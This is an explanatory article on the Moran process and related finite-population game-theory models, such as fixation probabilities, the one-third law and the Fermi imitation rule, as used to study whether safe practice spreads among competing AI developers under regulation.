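# The Moran process and finite-population game theory in models of AI regulation

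## What the Moran process is and how it came to be applied to AI regulation

The Moran process is a mathematical model of how one type replaces another in a population of fixed size. The statistician Patrick Moran introduced it in 1958 for use in genetics. Since 2019 a group of researchers has applied it and some closely related models to AI regulation. They treat AI developers as a small population whose members copy rivals that do well, and ask whether safe or unsafe practice will spread among them and what a regulator could change. They use models partly because data on the AI race are hard to come by, as Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) observe in *To regulate or not*, the first full model in this line of research.

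### Games, payoffs and fitness

A game, in the sense these researchers use, is any situation in which one party's earnings depend on what other parties do. Two companies hurrying to release the same kind of AI product are in a game, since each one's sales depend on how fast the other moves. A strategy is a rule for acting in the game, and the two simplest rules for a developer are to take safety precautions always or never. A payoff matrix lists what each strategy earns against every other. Here is one with invented numbers, in arbitrary units of profit:

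| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe developer earns | 3 | 1 |
| An unsafe developer earns | 4 | 2 |

An unsafe developer saves the cost of the precautions and moves faster, so it earns one unit more than a safe one would against the same rival. But when both developers are unsafe, each earns less than if both were safe, perhaps because accidents put customers off.

The population is the set of players who can copy one another, for instance the five companies that lead some branch of AI. Papers on AI write Z for its size and keep N for the number of teams in a single race, while the classic mathematical papers write N for the population. Fitness is the measure of success that decides how likely others are to copy a player. In the Moran process it depends on payoff through a simple formula:

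fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff

The selection intensity w, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly payoffs affect copying. If developers can see one another's profits and care about little else, w is close to 1. If profits are secret, or engineers choose their safety practices for reasons other than money, w is close to 0 and everyone has a fitness of about 1. Mutation is a switch to a randomly chosen strategy. A laboratory might let its testing programme lapse by oversight, or try a new precaution as an experiment. Both count as mutation in the models.

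### One step of the process

Suppose that two of the five developers are safe and three are unsafe, and that each competes with the other four. The fitness formula in this form comes from *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, a 2004 paper by Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, which defines a player's payoff as its average over all the other players. A safe developer has one safe rival and three unsafe ones, so it averages (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. An unsafe developer has two rivals of each kind, so it averages (4 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 3. With w = 0.5, a safe developer's fitness is 1.25 and an unsafe developer's is 2.

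Two random draws now follow. The first picks a developer to copy, with chances in proportion to fitness. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, a review of the field, compare this draw to a roulette wheel on which fitter players have wider fields. The two safe developers have 2.5 of the total fitness of 8.5, so the chance that one of them is copied is about 29 per cent. The second draw picks the developer whose strategy the copy will replace, with equal chances for all five. The number of safe developers rises to three if the first draw picks a safe developer and the second an unsafe one, which has a chance of 2.5/8.5 × 3/5, or about 18 per cent. The number falls to one if the first draw picks an unsafe developer and the second a safe one, which has a chance of 6/8.5 × 2/5, or about 28 per cent. Otherwise, both draws pick developers with the same strategy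 and the number stays at two.

Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, give the general rule. If i players out of Z use strategy A, with fitness f, and the rest use B, with fitness g, then

chance that i rises by one = i·f / (i·f + (Z − i)·g) × (Z − i)/Z

chance that i falls by one = (Z − i)·g / (i·f + (Z − i)·g) × i/Z

The step repeats until all the players use the same strategy. Without mutation, the population then stays that way, because there is no other strategy left to copy.

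In this model, a regulator changes the payoffs. The last row of the next table shows the same five developers when the regulator takes 2 units from every unsafe developer.

| Setting | Safe developers rise to three | Safe developers fall to one | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 24% | 24% | 52% |
| w = 0.5 | 18% | 28% | 54% |
| w = 1 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| w = 0.5, fine of 2 | 27% | 22% | 51% |

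Even with selection at full strength, a step in the less profitable direction is half as likely as one in the more profitable direction, so the fine makes safety more likely but does not guarantee it.

Fines can also make payoffs negative. Fitness must stay positive, so negative payoffs limit how large w can be, as Traulsen and Hauert point out. A fine of 4 would lower the unsafe developers' average payoff to −1, and w would then have to be below one half. Replacing the formula above with an exponential function of payoff removes this limit.

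### Births or imitation

In genetics, the two draws are a birth and a death. Strategies are encoded in the genome, and successful types leave more offspring without any reasoning. Traulsen and Hauert mention competing strains of bacteria as an example. They also give a cultural reading, in which players copy others who are doing well. This takes far less reasoning than players need in classical game theory. A "death" then means only that a developer drops its old way of working and adopts another's.

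All the work on AI relies on the second reading. It assumes that developers can see their rivals' practices and how well those rivals are doing, and that they adjust their own practices in response. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on markets for private AI regulators, defends this assumption explicitly. It argues that although few companies may have the capital to work at the cutting edge, AI has many applications that companies may want to pursue. It therefore considers a Moran process, in which players either explore at random or imitate more successful peers, a reasonable approximation. This argument rests on plausibility, and it would be less convincing for a handful of frontier laboratories with large strategy departments, which might be expected to work out their best move rather than simply copy others.

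### Very large populations, and what chance adds

For a very large population the randomness averages out, and a differential equation, the replicator equation, takes the place of the draws. Its rule is that a strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population's average and shrinks when it is below. With two strategies, let x be the share of safe developers, let a and b be what a safe developer earns against a safe and an unsafe rival, and let c and d be what an unsafe developer earns against the same two. Then

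dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − b − c + d)x + b − d]

The expression in square brackets is the payoff of safe developers minus that of unsafe ones, so its sign determines whether safe practice spreads or declines. For the invented matrix, it equals −1 for every value of x. Unsafe practice therefore dominates and spreads from any starting mix until everyone earns 2, although everyone would earn 3 if all developers were safe.

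If each strategy is the best response to itself (a > c and d > b), the population has two stable states, all safe and all unsafe, with a threshold between them at x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d). A safety standard might work like this if customers come to expect it only once enough companies meet it. If safe developers earn 5 against safe opponents and 0 against unsafe ones, while unsafe developers earn 3 and 1, the threshold is one third, and safe practice takes over from any starting share above that. Because the threshold is below one half, safe practice takes over from more than half of the possible starting shares, and game theorists call it risk-dominant.

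If each strategy does better than the other when it is rare (c > a and b > d), the two coexist in a stable mixture. For example, a lone careless developer may beat careful rivals on speed, while a lone careful developer among careless ones may win customers who have grown nervous. The last case is neutrality (a = c and b = d), in which payoffs favor neither strategy.

In a finite population, none of these outcomes is certain. In the five-developer example, with w = 0.5 and no fine, the safe minority disappears under the replicator equation, but under the Moran process its practice still has about a 17 per cent chance of spreading to all five developers. A textbook chapter entitled *Moran Process* gives an example with two stable states, in which one member of a reading group of four starts to cite a new preprint while the others cite the standard textbook. Under the replicator equation, the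 preprint would spread only if more than half the group cited it. Under the Moran process with w = 1, it has a 2/9 chance of taking over, slightly below the 1/4 chance it would have if payoffs made no difference. Stable mixtures are not permanent either, because without mutation one strategy must eventually die out by chance. Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size, so a mixture can last for a very long time in a large population.

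Small numbers also change the payoffs, because no developer competes against itself. In the invented matrix, a fine of 1 exactly cancels the gain from skipping precautions, so neither strategy has an advantage under the replicator equation. But among five developers, two of them safe, each unsafe developer has two safe rivals to profit from and each safe one has only one, so the unsafe developers still average 2 against 1.5. Taylor and colleagues described the general case, in which a game that is neutral in an infinite population can favour one strategy in every finite one. Removing the advantage takes a fine of 1.5 with five developers but about 1.02 with 100, so the correction is large only when there are few developers.

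Papers on AI often use both the replicator equation and simulations of finite populations. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) compares the two, and *Trust or Check?* (2026), on users' trust in AI systems, also uses both.

### From genetics to AI

Moran modified an older model by the geneticist Sewall Wright, in which a whole generation is replaced at once. He let births and deaths happen one at a time, so that generations overlap, and this made an exact solution possible. For decades the process was used mainly in population genetics. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in the 1970s, mostly assumed infinite populations. Around 2000, a few researchers simulated games in finite populations and disagreed about how much the results differed from those of the replicator equation.

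The two 2004 papers, by the same four people, replaced simulation with formulas. They kept Moran's two draws but let fitness come from a game, so that it changes with the mix of strategies. Nowak and colleagues used this to study the old puzzle of how cooperation can start among players who never cooperate. They showed that selection can favour a single tit-for-tat player, who cooperates first and then repeats the other side's last move, taking over such a population. In an infinite population, a lone tit-for-tat player would have no chance. They also found that w, which drops out of the replicator equation, matters a great deal in a finite population.

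The 2019 position paper *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, brought this approach to AI, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled an AI race as a game in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), where each team has reason to skimp on safety in order to finish first. Han and colleagues noted that teams in that model did not adapt their strategies over time, and that it did not include rewards or punishments. They proposed to begin with basic race models, asking how the number of teams, their beliefs about the risk and their unequal capacities affect the outcome. They would then add incentives that teams apply to one another, such as refusing to share knowledge with a team that cuts corners, and after that incentives from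 institutions.

They also explained why existing models of climate negotiations were unsuitable. A climate disaster hits everyone who failed to prevent it, whereas they thought a team that ignores safety bears more of the risk itself. This assumption matters because a developer that bears less of the harm has less self-interested reason to be careful.

The position paper included a first, small model with 100 players. In each round a team could follow the precautions (SAFE) or skip them and move faster (UNSAFE), and the winner received a large prize. When the prize was large enough, teams that were always unsafe took over across a wide range of settings. A relative of tit-for-tat, the strategy that had been so successful in 2004, lost to them because its safe first move put it behind in the race. *To regulate or not* developed this into the full model later that year and argued that regulation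 helps only under certain combinations of risk and speed.

The research has since grown to cover users, regulators and the media. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares the predictions of such a model with the choices of experimental subjects. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), who include some of the field's founders, write that existing models neglect the society around the developers and concentrate on winner-takes-all races, even though open and proprietary AI models may well continue to coexist.

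Strictly speaking, most of this work does not use the Moran process. Both 2019 papers use the pairwise comparison process, in which a player compares its payoff with another player's and copies that player with a probability that depends on the difference. Even *Both eyes open*, which names the Moran process, bases imitation on differences in payoff. The two processes share much of their mathematics. Traulsen and Hauert derive the chance of a takeover for any process in which one player changes at a time, and the copying rule affects their result only through the probability that the number of A players falls divided by the probability that it rises.

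## What has been proved about fixation and stability in finite populations

A strategy reaches fixation when every player uses it. Its fixation probability, ρ, is the chance that it reaches fixation when one player starts with it and all the others start with a different strategy. Most proved results about the Moran process concern ρ, and their proofs use a formula that can be derived in a few lines.

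### The chance of a takeover

Suppose that i of the Z players use strategy A and the rest use B, and let φ(i) be the chance that A takes over from there. Two values are obvious: φ(0) = 0, because nobody is left to copy, and φ(Z) = 1. For the numbers in between, Traulsen and Hauert look one step ahead. The number of A players rises by one, falls by one or stays the same, so

φ(i) = chance of a rise × φ(i + 1) + chance of a fall × φ(i − 1) + chance of no change × φ(i)

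The three chances add up to 1, which allows a rearrangement in terms of the gaps between neighbouring values:

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = γ(i) × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)], where γ(i) = chance of a fall / chance of a rise

Each gap is the previous gap multiplied by γ. The first gap is φ(1) itself, the next is γ(1)φ(1), the one after that is γ(1)γ(2)φ(1), and so on. Together the gaps cover the whole distance from 0 to 1. Adding them up and solving for φ(1), which is ρ, gives

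ρ = 1 / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)···γ(Z − 1)]

If payoffs make no difference, a fall is always as likely as a rise, so every γ is 1, the bracket adds up to Z, and ρ = 1/Z. Selection "favours" A replacing B if ρ is above this neutral benchmark, and "opposes" it if ρ is below.

In the Moran process, γ(i) is B's fitness divided by A's. For the five developers of the previous section, with w = 0.5, no fine and only one safe developer, the four values of γ are 1.75, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.43. The bracket then adds up to 15.75, so the safe developer's practice has a 6.3 per cent chance of taking over. The neutral chance is 20 per cent, so selection opposes safety. A fine of 2 on every unsafe developer raises the chance to 30.5 per cent. Selection then favours safety, although the safe practice is still more likely to die out than to take over.

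The formula becomes shorter when fitness does not depend on who else is in the population. If A's fitness is always r times B's, every γ is 1/r and the sum is a geometric series:

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^Z)

| Relative fitness r | Z = 5 | Z = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.000003 |
| 1 (neutral) | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.091 |

With 100 players, a practice that is 10 per cent better than the prevailing one is nine times as likely to take over as one that is equally good, and a practice that is 10 per cent worse will almost never take over. With five players, the outcome depends mostly on chance, and a practice that is 10 per cent worse still takes over about one time in six.

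### The one-third law

In a game, A's advantage changes as A spreads, and the exact formula no longer shows at a glance which payoffs make ρ larger than 1/Z. Nowak and colleagues found that the answer becomes simple when selection is weak, meaning that w is close to 0. As before, A earns a against A and b against B, while B earns c and d against the same two. For small enough w, selection favours A replacing B if

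a(Z − 2) + b(2Z − 1) > c(Z + 1) + d(2Z − 4)

These coefficients give the most weight to what A earns while it is rare. Under weak selection, each product of γs is roughly 1 minus w times a sum of payoff differences between A and B. The difference at i = 1 enters every product in the bracket, the difference at i = 2 enters all but one, and the difference at i = Z − 1 enters only the last, so the weight falls steadily as A spreads. The weighted average of i is (Z + 1)/3. Since the payoff difference is linear in i, the condition reduces to A earning more than B when (Z + 1)/3 players use A. With five developers, this means comparing payoffs when two use A. With two developers, it means comparing them when one uses A, where A earns b and B earns c.

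In a large population, the comparison is at a share of one third, and the condition becomes

a + 2b > c + 2d

If each strategy is the best response to itself, this condition is equivalent to the threshold x* above which A spreads in an infinite population being below one third, so it is called the one-third law. Traulsen and Hauert give the intuition that an invader, over the course of its invasion, meets its own kind in a third of its encounters and the other kind in two thirds. By symmetry, selection favours B replacing A only if x* is above two thirds. If x* is between one third and two thirds, selection opposes both replacements, and a population tends to keep whichever strategy it already has.

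A regulator can apply the one-third law using only the four payoffs, without analysing the whole random process. In the previous section's example of a safety standard (payoffs of 5 and 0 for safe developers, 3 and 1 for unsafe ones), the threshold is exactly one third, so in a very large population any fine on unsafe developers would make selection favour a lone safe one. With Z developers, the full condition requires a fine above 3/(Z − 1), which is about 0.03 for 100 developers and 0.75 for five.

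### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

Nowak and colleagues applied their condition to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate earn 3 each and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. Against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat loses the first round and defects from then on, so it earns 9 and the defector earns 14. Two constant defectors earn 10 each.

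In an infinite population, tit-for-tat spreads only if more than (10 − 9)/(30 − 9 − 14 + 10) = 1/17 of players, or about 6 per cent, already use it. In a finite population of Z players under weak selection, the condition for selection to favour its fixation is 14Z > 43, which holds for four or more players. With three players it just fails, because 14Z is 42.

Tit-for-tat needs longer interactions in smaller populations. The average number of rounds must exceed 10.5 with three players, 6.75 with four, and 3 in a large population.

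The weak-selection approximation gives only the sign of the effect, but the exact formula also gives its size. With ten players and w = 0.1, a lone tit-for-tat player has a 15 per cent chance of converting a population of defectors, compared with 10 per cent under neutral drift. A lone defector among nine tit-for-tat players has about a 2 per cent chance of taking over. A single reciprocator is therefore more likely to take over than a single defector, even though it initially earns less than everyone around it.

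Nowak and colleagues also found that tit-for-tat does best in populations of intermediate size. In a very small population, helping a competitor is a serious handicap. In a very large one, tit-for-tat stays rare long enough for selection to eliminate it.

### Stability that depends on the number of players

The classic definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) assumes an infinite population. B is an ESS if a vanishingly small share of A players does worse than the B players around it, which is the case if d > b. This condition is too weak to guarantee stability in a finite population. In the tit-for-tat example, always-defect is an ESS, yet selection can favour its replacement by tit-for-tat.

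Nowak and colleagues therefore proposed a definition for a population of a given size, ESS_N. It has two conditions:

- Selection opposes invasion. A single A player among B players has a lower fitness than they have, which means that b(Z − 1) < c + d(Z − 2).
- Selection opposes replacement. The fixation probability of a single A player is below 1/Z. Under weak selection, this is the inequality of the one-third law with its sign reversed.

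If there are more than two strategies, B has to pass both tests against each of the others. In a large population, the tests become d > b and x* > 1/3, so being a classic ESS is necessary but not sufficient for being an ESS_N. In a small population, it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Two examples in the 2004 paper show how much can depend on population size. In the first, A and B are both classic ESSs. Up to 12 players, only B is an ESS_N. From 13 to 52 players both are, and from 53 players only A is. These thresholds arise when A earns 20 against A and 0 against B, while B earns 17 against A and 1 against B. In a small population, encounters between A and B make up a large part of every player's payoff, and they favour B. In a large one, A players meet each other often enough to earn more than B players once they exceed a quarter of the population, and that share is low enough for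 chance to bring them there.

The second example is stranger because B dominates A, meaning that it earns more against either opponent. Yet only A is an ESS_N in populations of up to 17 players. Both strategies are ESS_N from 18 to 21 players, and only B is from 22 onward. These thresholds fit payoffs of 1 against A and 28 against B for strategy A, and 2 against A and 30 against B for strategy B.

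Taylor and colleagues classified games between two strategies, A and B, by whether selection favours A invading B, B invading A, A replacing B and B replacing A. The four answers could combine in 16 ways, but theorems rule out all but eight. An infinite population has only three possible cases, apart from ties and from swapping the names of the strategies. The same payoffs can lead to several of the eight cases in turn as the population grows. In the next table, A earns 3.1 and 1.02 and B earns 3 and 1, so A earns 2 to 3 per cent more than B against either strategy.

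| Population size | A lone A player among Bs | A lone B player among As | Selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 21 | does worse | does better | B replacing A |
| 22 to 30 | does worse | does worse | B replacing A |
| 31 to 50 | does worse | does worse | neither replacement |
| 51 to 101 | does worse | does worse | A replacing B |
| 102 or more | does better | does worse | A replacing B |

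If A were a safety practice that paid for itself, selection would still work against it among 20 developers. The advantage here is small, and with a larger one, selection would favor A in smaller populations. But one would expect a small advantage when a regulator tries to set the lowest fine or subsidy that works.

Nowak and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the chance that a strategy that resists invasion will still be replaced. Suppose that w = 1, that A players earn an enormous payoff a from each other, and that B players earn nothing from A players. Only the first step is then difficult for A, and its chance of taking over approaches b/(b + d). If b is 1 and d is 2, a lone A player that earns half as much as its rivals still takes over one time in three, in a population of any finite size. However, this requires a to grow with the population. For any fixed payoffs with d > b and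 any fixed w above 0, the chance of replacement shrinks to zero as the population grows.

*On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* proves that for any finite population size, however large, there are biologically sensible situations in which selection opposes a mutant's invasion but favours its fixation. A large population is therefore not enough to make the infinite model safe to use. The paper also points out that which strategies are ESS_N depends in general on the selection process, whereas the classic definition does not depend on such details.

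### Gaining by harming rivals

A dominated strategy can win in a small population because imitation depends on relative payoffs. In a population of two, one player uses A and earns b, and the other uses B and earns c. The player who earns more is more likely to be copied. What A would earn against another A is irrelevant, because there is no other A. Taylor and colleagues proved that whenever b > c, selection favours A in every population below a certain size. They trace the idea to the economist Mark Schaffer, who observed in 1988 that in a finite population the strategy with the highest absolute payoff need not have the highest relative payoff. Biologists call behaviour that lowers others' payoffs in this way "spiteful".

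This effect fades quickly as the number of developers, Z, grows. Suppose a practice lowers its user's payoff by k and the rival's by h in every encounter. The user's average payoff falls by k, but each rival's falls by only h/(Z − 1), because a rival meets the user in one of its Z − 1 encounters. The practice therefore gives its user a relative advantage if h is larger than k(Z − 1). With two developers, the rival's loss only has to exceed the user's. With five, it has to be more than four times as large, and with 100, more than 99 times.

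In the purest case, a player's strategy has no effect on what it earns from a given opponent. Taylor and colleagues analysed a game in which everybody earns 3 from meeting an A player and 1 from meeting a B player. With w = 1, a lone B player has a fixation probability of 3/(2Z), compared with 1/(2Z) for a lone A player. The previous section's five developers have the same payoffs after a fine of 1, so unsafe practice would still have a 30 per cent chance of spreading from one developer to all five, and safe practice only a 10 per cent chance.

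Economists know the same effect from markets with few firms. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus their total output. Firms that maximise profit are usually predicted to make 4 units each and earn 16. If one expands to 5 units, its profit drops to 15, but its rival's drops to 12. Anyone who copies the more profitable firm will therefore copy the one that expanded, and this repeats with each further expansion until both firms make 6 units and earn nothing. Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that firms which imitate the most profitable competitor, and occasionally experiment, end up at this competitive output whatever their number, which benefits buyers. In an AI race, imitation could similarly spread a practice that hurts the developer who adopts it, as long as it hurts rivals more.

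Taylor and colleagues report a companion result for populations in which new strategies appear very rarely. In a small population, the process can spend almost all its time at a spiteful strategy that another strategy dominates. In a large population, spite no longer matters except in borderline cases.

All this assumes that developers compare themselves with one another. A company that looked only at changes in its own profit would have no reason to copy a practice that lowered it.

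### How long a takeover takes

Traulsen and Hauert derive the average time a takeover needs, which the fixation probability does not give, by the same one-step-ahead reasoning, adding one unit of time for each step. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof, 2006) gives an average of Z(Z − 1) steps for a single mutant that takes over under neutrality. If Z steps make up a year, so that each developer's practice comes up for replacement about once a year, a successful takeover would take an average of four years among five developers and 99 years among 100.

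If selection leads to a single strategy, fixation is faster than under neutrality, and the time grows only about as fast as Z ln Z, where Z is the number of players. If selection leads to a stable mixture, the time grows exponentially with Z. The next table gives the average number of steps from an even split to fixation, with w = 1. In the game with two stable states, players earn 2 against their own kind and 1 against the other kind. In the game with a stable mixture, they earn 1 against their own kind and 2 against the other kind.

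| Players | Payoffs make no difference | Two stable states | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 44 | 116 |
| 20 | 268 | 136 | 1,124 |
| 40 | 1,089 | 378 | about 44,600 |

In a stable mixture, selection pushes the population back towards the middle. To reach an edge, the population must take a long run of steps against selection. Each additional player lengthens the run and makes it less likely, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. On the yearly timescale, ten developers would keep their mixture for about 12 years and 40 developers for more than 1,100.

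Traulsen and Hauert stress that the times vary widely around these averages. An individual industry could therefore settle much sooner or later. They conclude that fixation probabilities are of limited interest for games with a stable mixture in a large population, because fixation practically never occurs. A regulator would want to know the mixture instead.

The stable mixture can be a poor predictor of which strategy eventually takes over. Chalub and Souza (2014), in *Fixation in large populations*, showed that unless selection is weak, a strategy used by nearly everyone in the stable mixture may still be almost certain to die out. Under weak selection, one strategy is nearly sure to win, as if it dominated the other, unless the mixture is close to half and half.

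### Where the one-third law stops holding

The one-third law holds only when selection is weak relative to population size. Traulsen and colleagues found that the relevant quantity is Zw, the population size multiplied by the intensity of selection. Chance dominates and the law holds when Zw is far below 1. If Zw is far above 1, the classic ESS condition applies, and selection never favours replacing a strategy that is the best response to itself. Between these extremes there is no universal fraction like one third, because the critical threshold depends on all four payoffs. Chalub and Souza also distinguish three regimes, quasi-neutral, balanced and selection-driven, and the one-third law belongs to the quasi-neutral one.

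For five developers, Zw is small only if w is well below 0.2. In the safety standard example, a fine of 0.75 was enough under weak selection to raise a lone safe developer's chance of fixation to the neutral 20 per cent. With w = 0.5, the exact formula gives a chance of only 15 per cent for the same fine, and reaching 20 per cent takes a fine of about 1.1. With w = 1, a lone safe developer has a payoff and a fitness of 0, so nobody ever copies it. No fine on the others can change that, but a subsidy to the first safe developer would.

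A related difficulty is that when theorists assume both weak selection and a large population, the result depends on which limit they take first, as Sample and Allen (2016) proved in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*. With constant fitness r = 1 + s, ρ is approximately 1/Z + s/2 if selection becomes weak first. If the population becomes large first, ρ is approximately s for positive s and zero otherwise. With r = 1.1 and five players, the first approximation gives 0.25 and the second 0.1, while the true value is 0.24. With 100 players, they give 0.06 and 0.1, and the true value is 0.091.

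In a game, the order in which the two limits are taken can change whether selection favours A, as well as A's fixation probability. If the weak-selection limit is taken first, the condition for A's fixation probability to exceed the neutral benchmark is a + 2b > c + 2d. If the large-population limit is taken first, the condition is b > d and a + b ≥ c + d, leaving aside the case b = d. A strategy that does worse while it is rare, such as tit-for-tat, can satisfy the first condition but never the second. Sample and Allen also found that, in either order and ties apart, A replaces B more easily than B replaces A if a + b > c + d, which is the condition for risk dominance.

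The copying rule matters less. Pfaffelhuber and Vogt (2012), in *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift*, gave two proofs of the one-third law, both of which trace players' ancestry backwards in time. Only the second is new, as the first follows earlier work by Ladret and Lessard. Pfaffelhuber and Vogt also list earlier proofs for Sewall Wright's older model and for a broad class of related models. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, considered both the Moran process and pairwise comparison processes. The law holds for both as long as a small difference in payoff has a proportionate effect on fitness or on the chance of imitation.

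Rules that lack this property are easy to construct. Wu and colleagues give one in which the chance of imitation depends on the cube of the payoff difference, and another in which fitness depends on the cube of the payoff. Small differences then have almost no effect while large ones have a great effect, and the one-third law fails except in special games. The law also does not apply to players who only ever copy someone more successful. Weak selection has no meaning for them, because they never move in the less profitable direction, however small the difference in payoff. Companies could plausibly behave in either way. A developer might well ignore a rival's slightly better results and overhaul its safety practices only when the gap became alarming.

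## The imitation process that the governance models use

Most models of AI governance replace Moran's two draws with a comparison between two players. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, called this the pairwise comparison process and worked out its fixation probabilities. At each step, chance picks one player who may change strategy and another who serves as a role model. The first player copies the role model with probability

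1 / (1 + exp[−β × (role model's payoff − own payoff)])

This is the Fermi rule. Its function comes from statistical mechanics, where β is the inverse of temperature. Here β is the selection intensity, and it can take any value from 0 upwards. At β = 0, the player has a 50 per cent chance of copying the other player, whatever either earns. At β = 1, the player has a 73 per cent chance of copying someone who earns one unit more and a 27 per cent chance of copying someone who earns one unit less. At β = 10, the player almost never copies someone who earns one unit less.

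Take the five developers of the first section again, two of them safe with an average payoff of 1.5 and three unsafe with an average of 3. The chance of drawing an unsafe developer with a safe role model is 3/5 × 2/5, or 24 per cent. With β = 1, the unsafe developer then copies the safe one with a probability of 18 per cent, so the number of safe developers rises with a chance of about 4 per cent. It falls with a chance of about 20 per cent. The ratio of the two, the γ of the previous section, is exp(1.5), and in general

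γ(i) = exp[−β × (A's payoff − B's payoff)]

### How far it agrees with the Moran process

If β is small, this ratio is roughly 1 − β × (A's payoff − B's payoff), and the Moran process has the same ratio with w in place of β. The two processes therefore have the same fixation probabilities to first order, but the imitation process is slower. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (Huang, Chen and Wang, 2018) calculates that a neutral mutant that takes over needs 2Z(Z − 1) steps on average, twice as many as in the Moran process, because half of the comparisons end without copying.

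Under strong selection the agreement ends. The next table gives the chance that a single safe developer's practice spreads to all five.

| Process | No fine | Fine of 2 on unsafe developers |
|---|---|---|
| Moran, w = 0.1 | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Pairwise comparison, β = 0.1 | 14.5% | 22.0% |
| Moran, w = 1 | 3.2% | 43.8% |
| Pairwise comparison, β = 1 | 0.2% | 42.9% |
| Pairwise comparison, β = 10 | practically 0 | 99.3% |

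With the usual fitness formula, selection in the Moran process is strongest at w = 1, where fitness equals payoff and a player who earns twice as much is only twice as likely to be copied. The pairwise comparison process has no upper limit on selection strength, which is set by β. At β = 10, the same fine turns near-certain failure into near-certain success, so a modeller who picks a high β is assuming that players respond to incentives almost deterministically.

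The processes also respond differently to a payment that every developer receives. Suppose a government gives each developer 10 units regardless of its behavior. In the Moran process with w = 1, this greatly weakens selection, because payoffs of 1.5 and 3 become 11.5 and 13, which are much closer in proportion. The payment has no effect in the pairwise comparison process, and neither does any other feature of the game that cancels out of the payoff difference. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) also points this out. If fitness is an exponential function of payoff, the Moran process has the same γ as the Fermi rule, and the fixation probabilities agree at every intensity of selection.

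β multiplies payoffs, so its size means little unless we know the units of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. Traulsen and colleagues added up each player's payoffs over all opponents instead of averaging them. With 100 players, this makes selection 99 times as strong for the same β.

In a very large population, the share x of A players follows

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × tanh[β/2 × (A's payoff − B's payoff)]

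The function tanh is close to its argument for small values and levels off at 1, so this equation approximates the replicator equation, apart from its speed, when β times the payoff difference is small. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), which uses the Fermi rule in a governance model, goes too far in stating that β = 1 gives the replicator equation and an infinite β gives best responses. With β = 1, the payoff differences must also be small. With an infinite β, imitators still can't adopt a strategy that nobody uses, even if it is the best response.

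### From pairs of strategies to a long-run average

The fixation formula handles two strategies at a time, but governance models usually have three or more. With three strategies and 100 players, there are 5,151 possible mixes of strategies in the population. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that if mutation is very rare, long-run analysis needs only the three mixes in which everyone plays the same strategy.

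The governance models rely on the small-mutation limit, in which new strategies appear so rarely that each one has taken over the population or died out before the next arrives. The population is therefore uniform nearly all the time and occasionally jumps from one uniform state to another. The probability of a jump from "everyone uses i" to "everyone uses j" is the chance that a j mutant appears, multiplied by the fixation probability of j among i players. These jumps form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The chain's stationary distribution gives the share of time it spends in each state over the long run. Fudenberg and Imhof showed that the shares for the full process approach those of this chain as the mutation rate goes to zero.

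Almost every AI governance paper that uses this method starts from a payoff matrix, computes a fixation probability for each ordered pair of strategies, and solves for the stationary distribution. Here is an example with 100 developers, a neutral benchmark of 0.01 and invented fixation probabilities. The strategies are Always Safe (AS), Always Unsafe (AU) and Conditionally Safe (CS), which starts safe and then copies the rival's last action.

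| All developers now use | A lone AS takes over | A lone AU takes over | A lone CS takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | – | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| AU | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| CS | 0.01 | 0 | – |

Neither AS nor CS ever makes the first unsafe move, so they behave identically when they play each other and replace each other at the neutral rate. The zeros stand for chances too small to matter.

Over the long run, the population enters each state as often as it leaves. It leaves AS at a rate of 0.06 + 0.01 and enters it only from CS, at a rate of 0.01, so the share of CS is seven times that of AS. It leaves AU at a rate of 0.03 and enters it only from AS, at a rate of 0.06, so the share of AU is twice that of AS. The shares add up to 1, so they are 10 per cent for AS, 20 per cent for AU and 70 per cent for CS. The mutation rate multiplies the rate of every jump equally, so it cancels out. If a new policy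 doubled the chance of CS replacing AU from 0.03 to 0.06, the share of AU would drop from 20 to 11 per cent.

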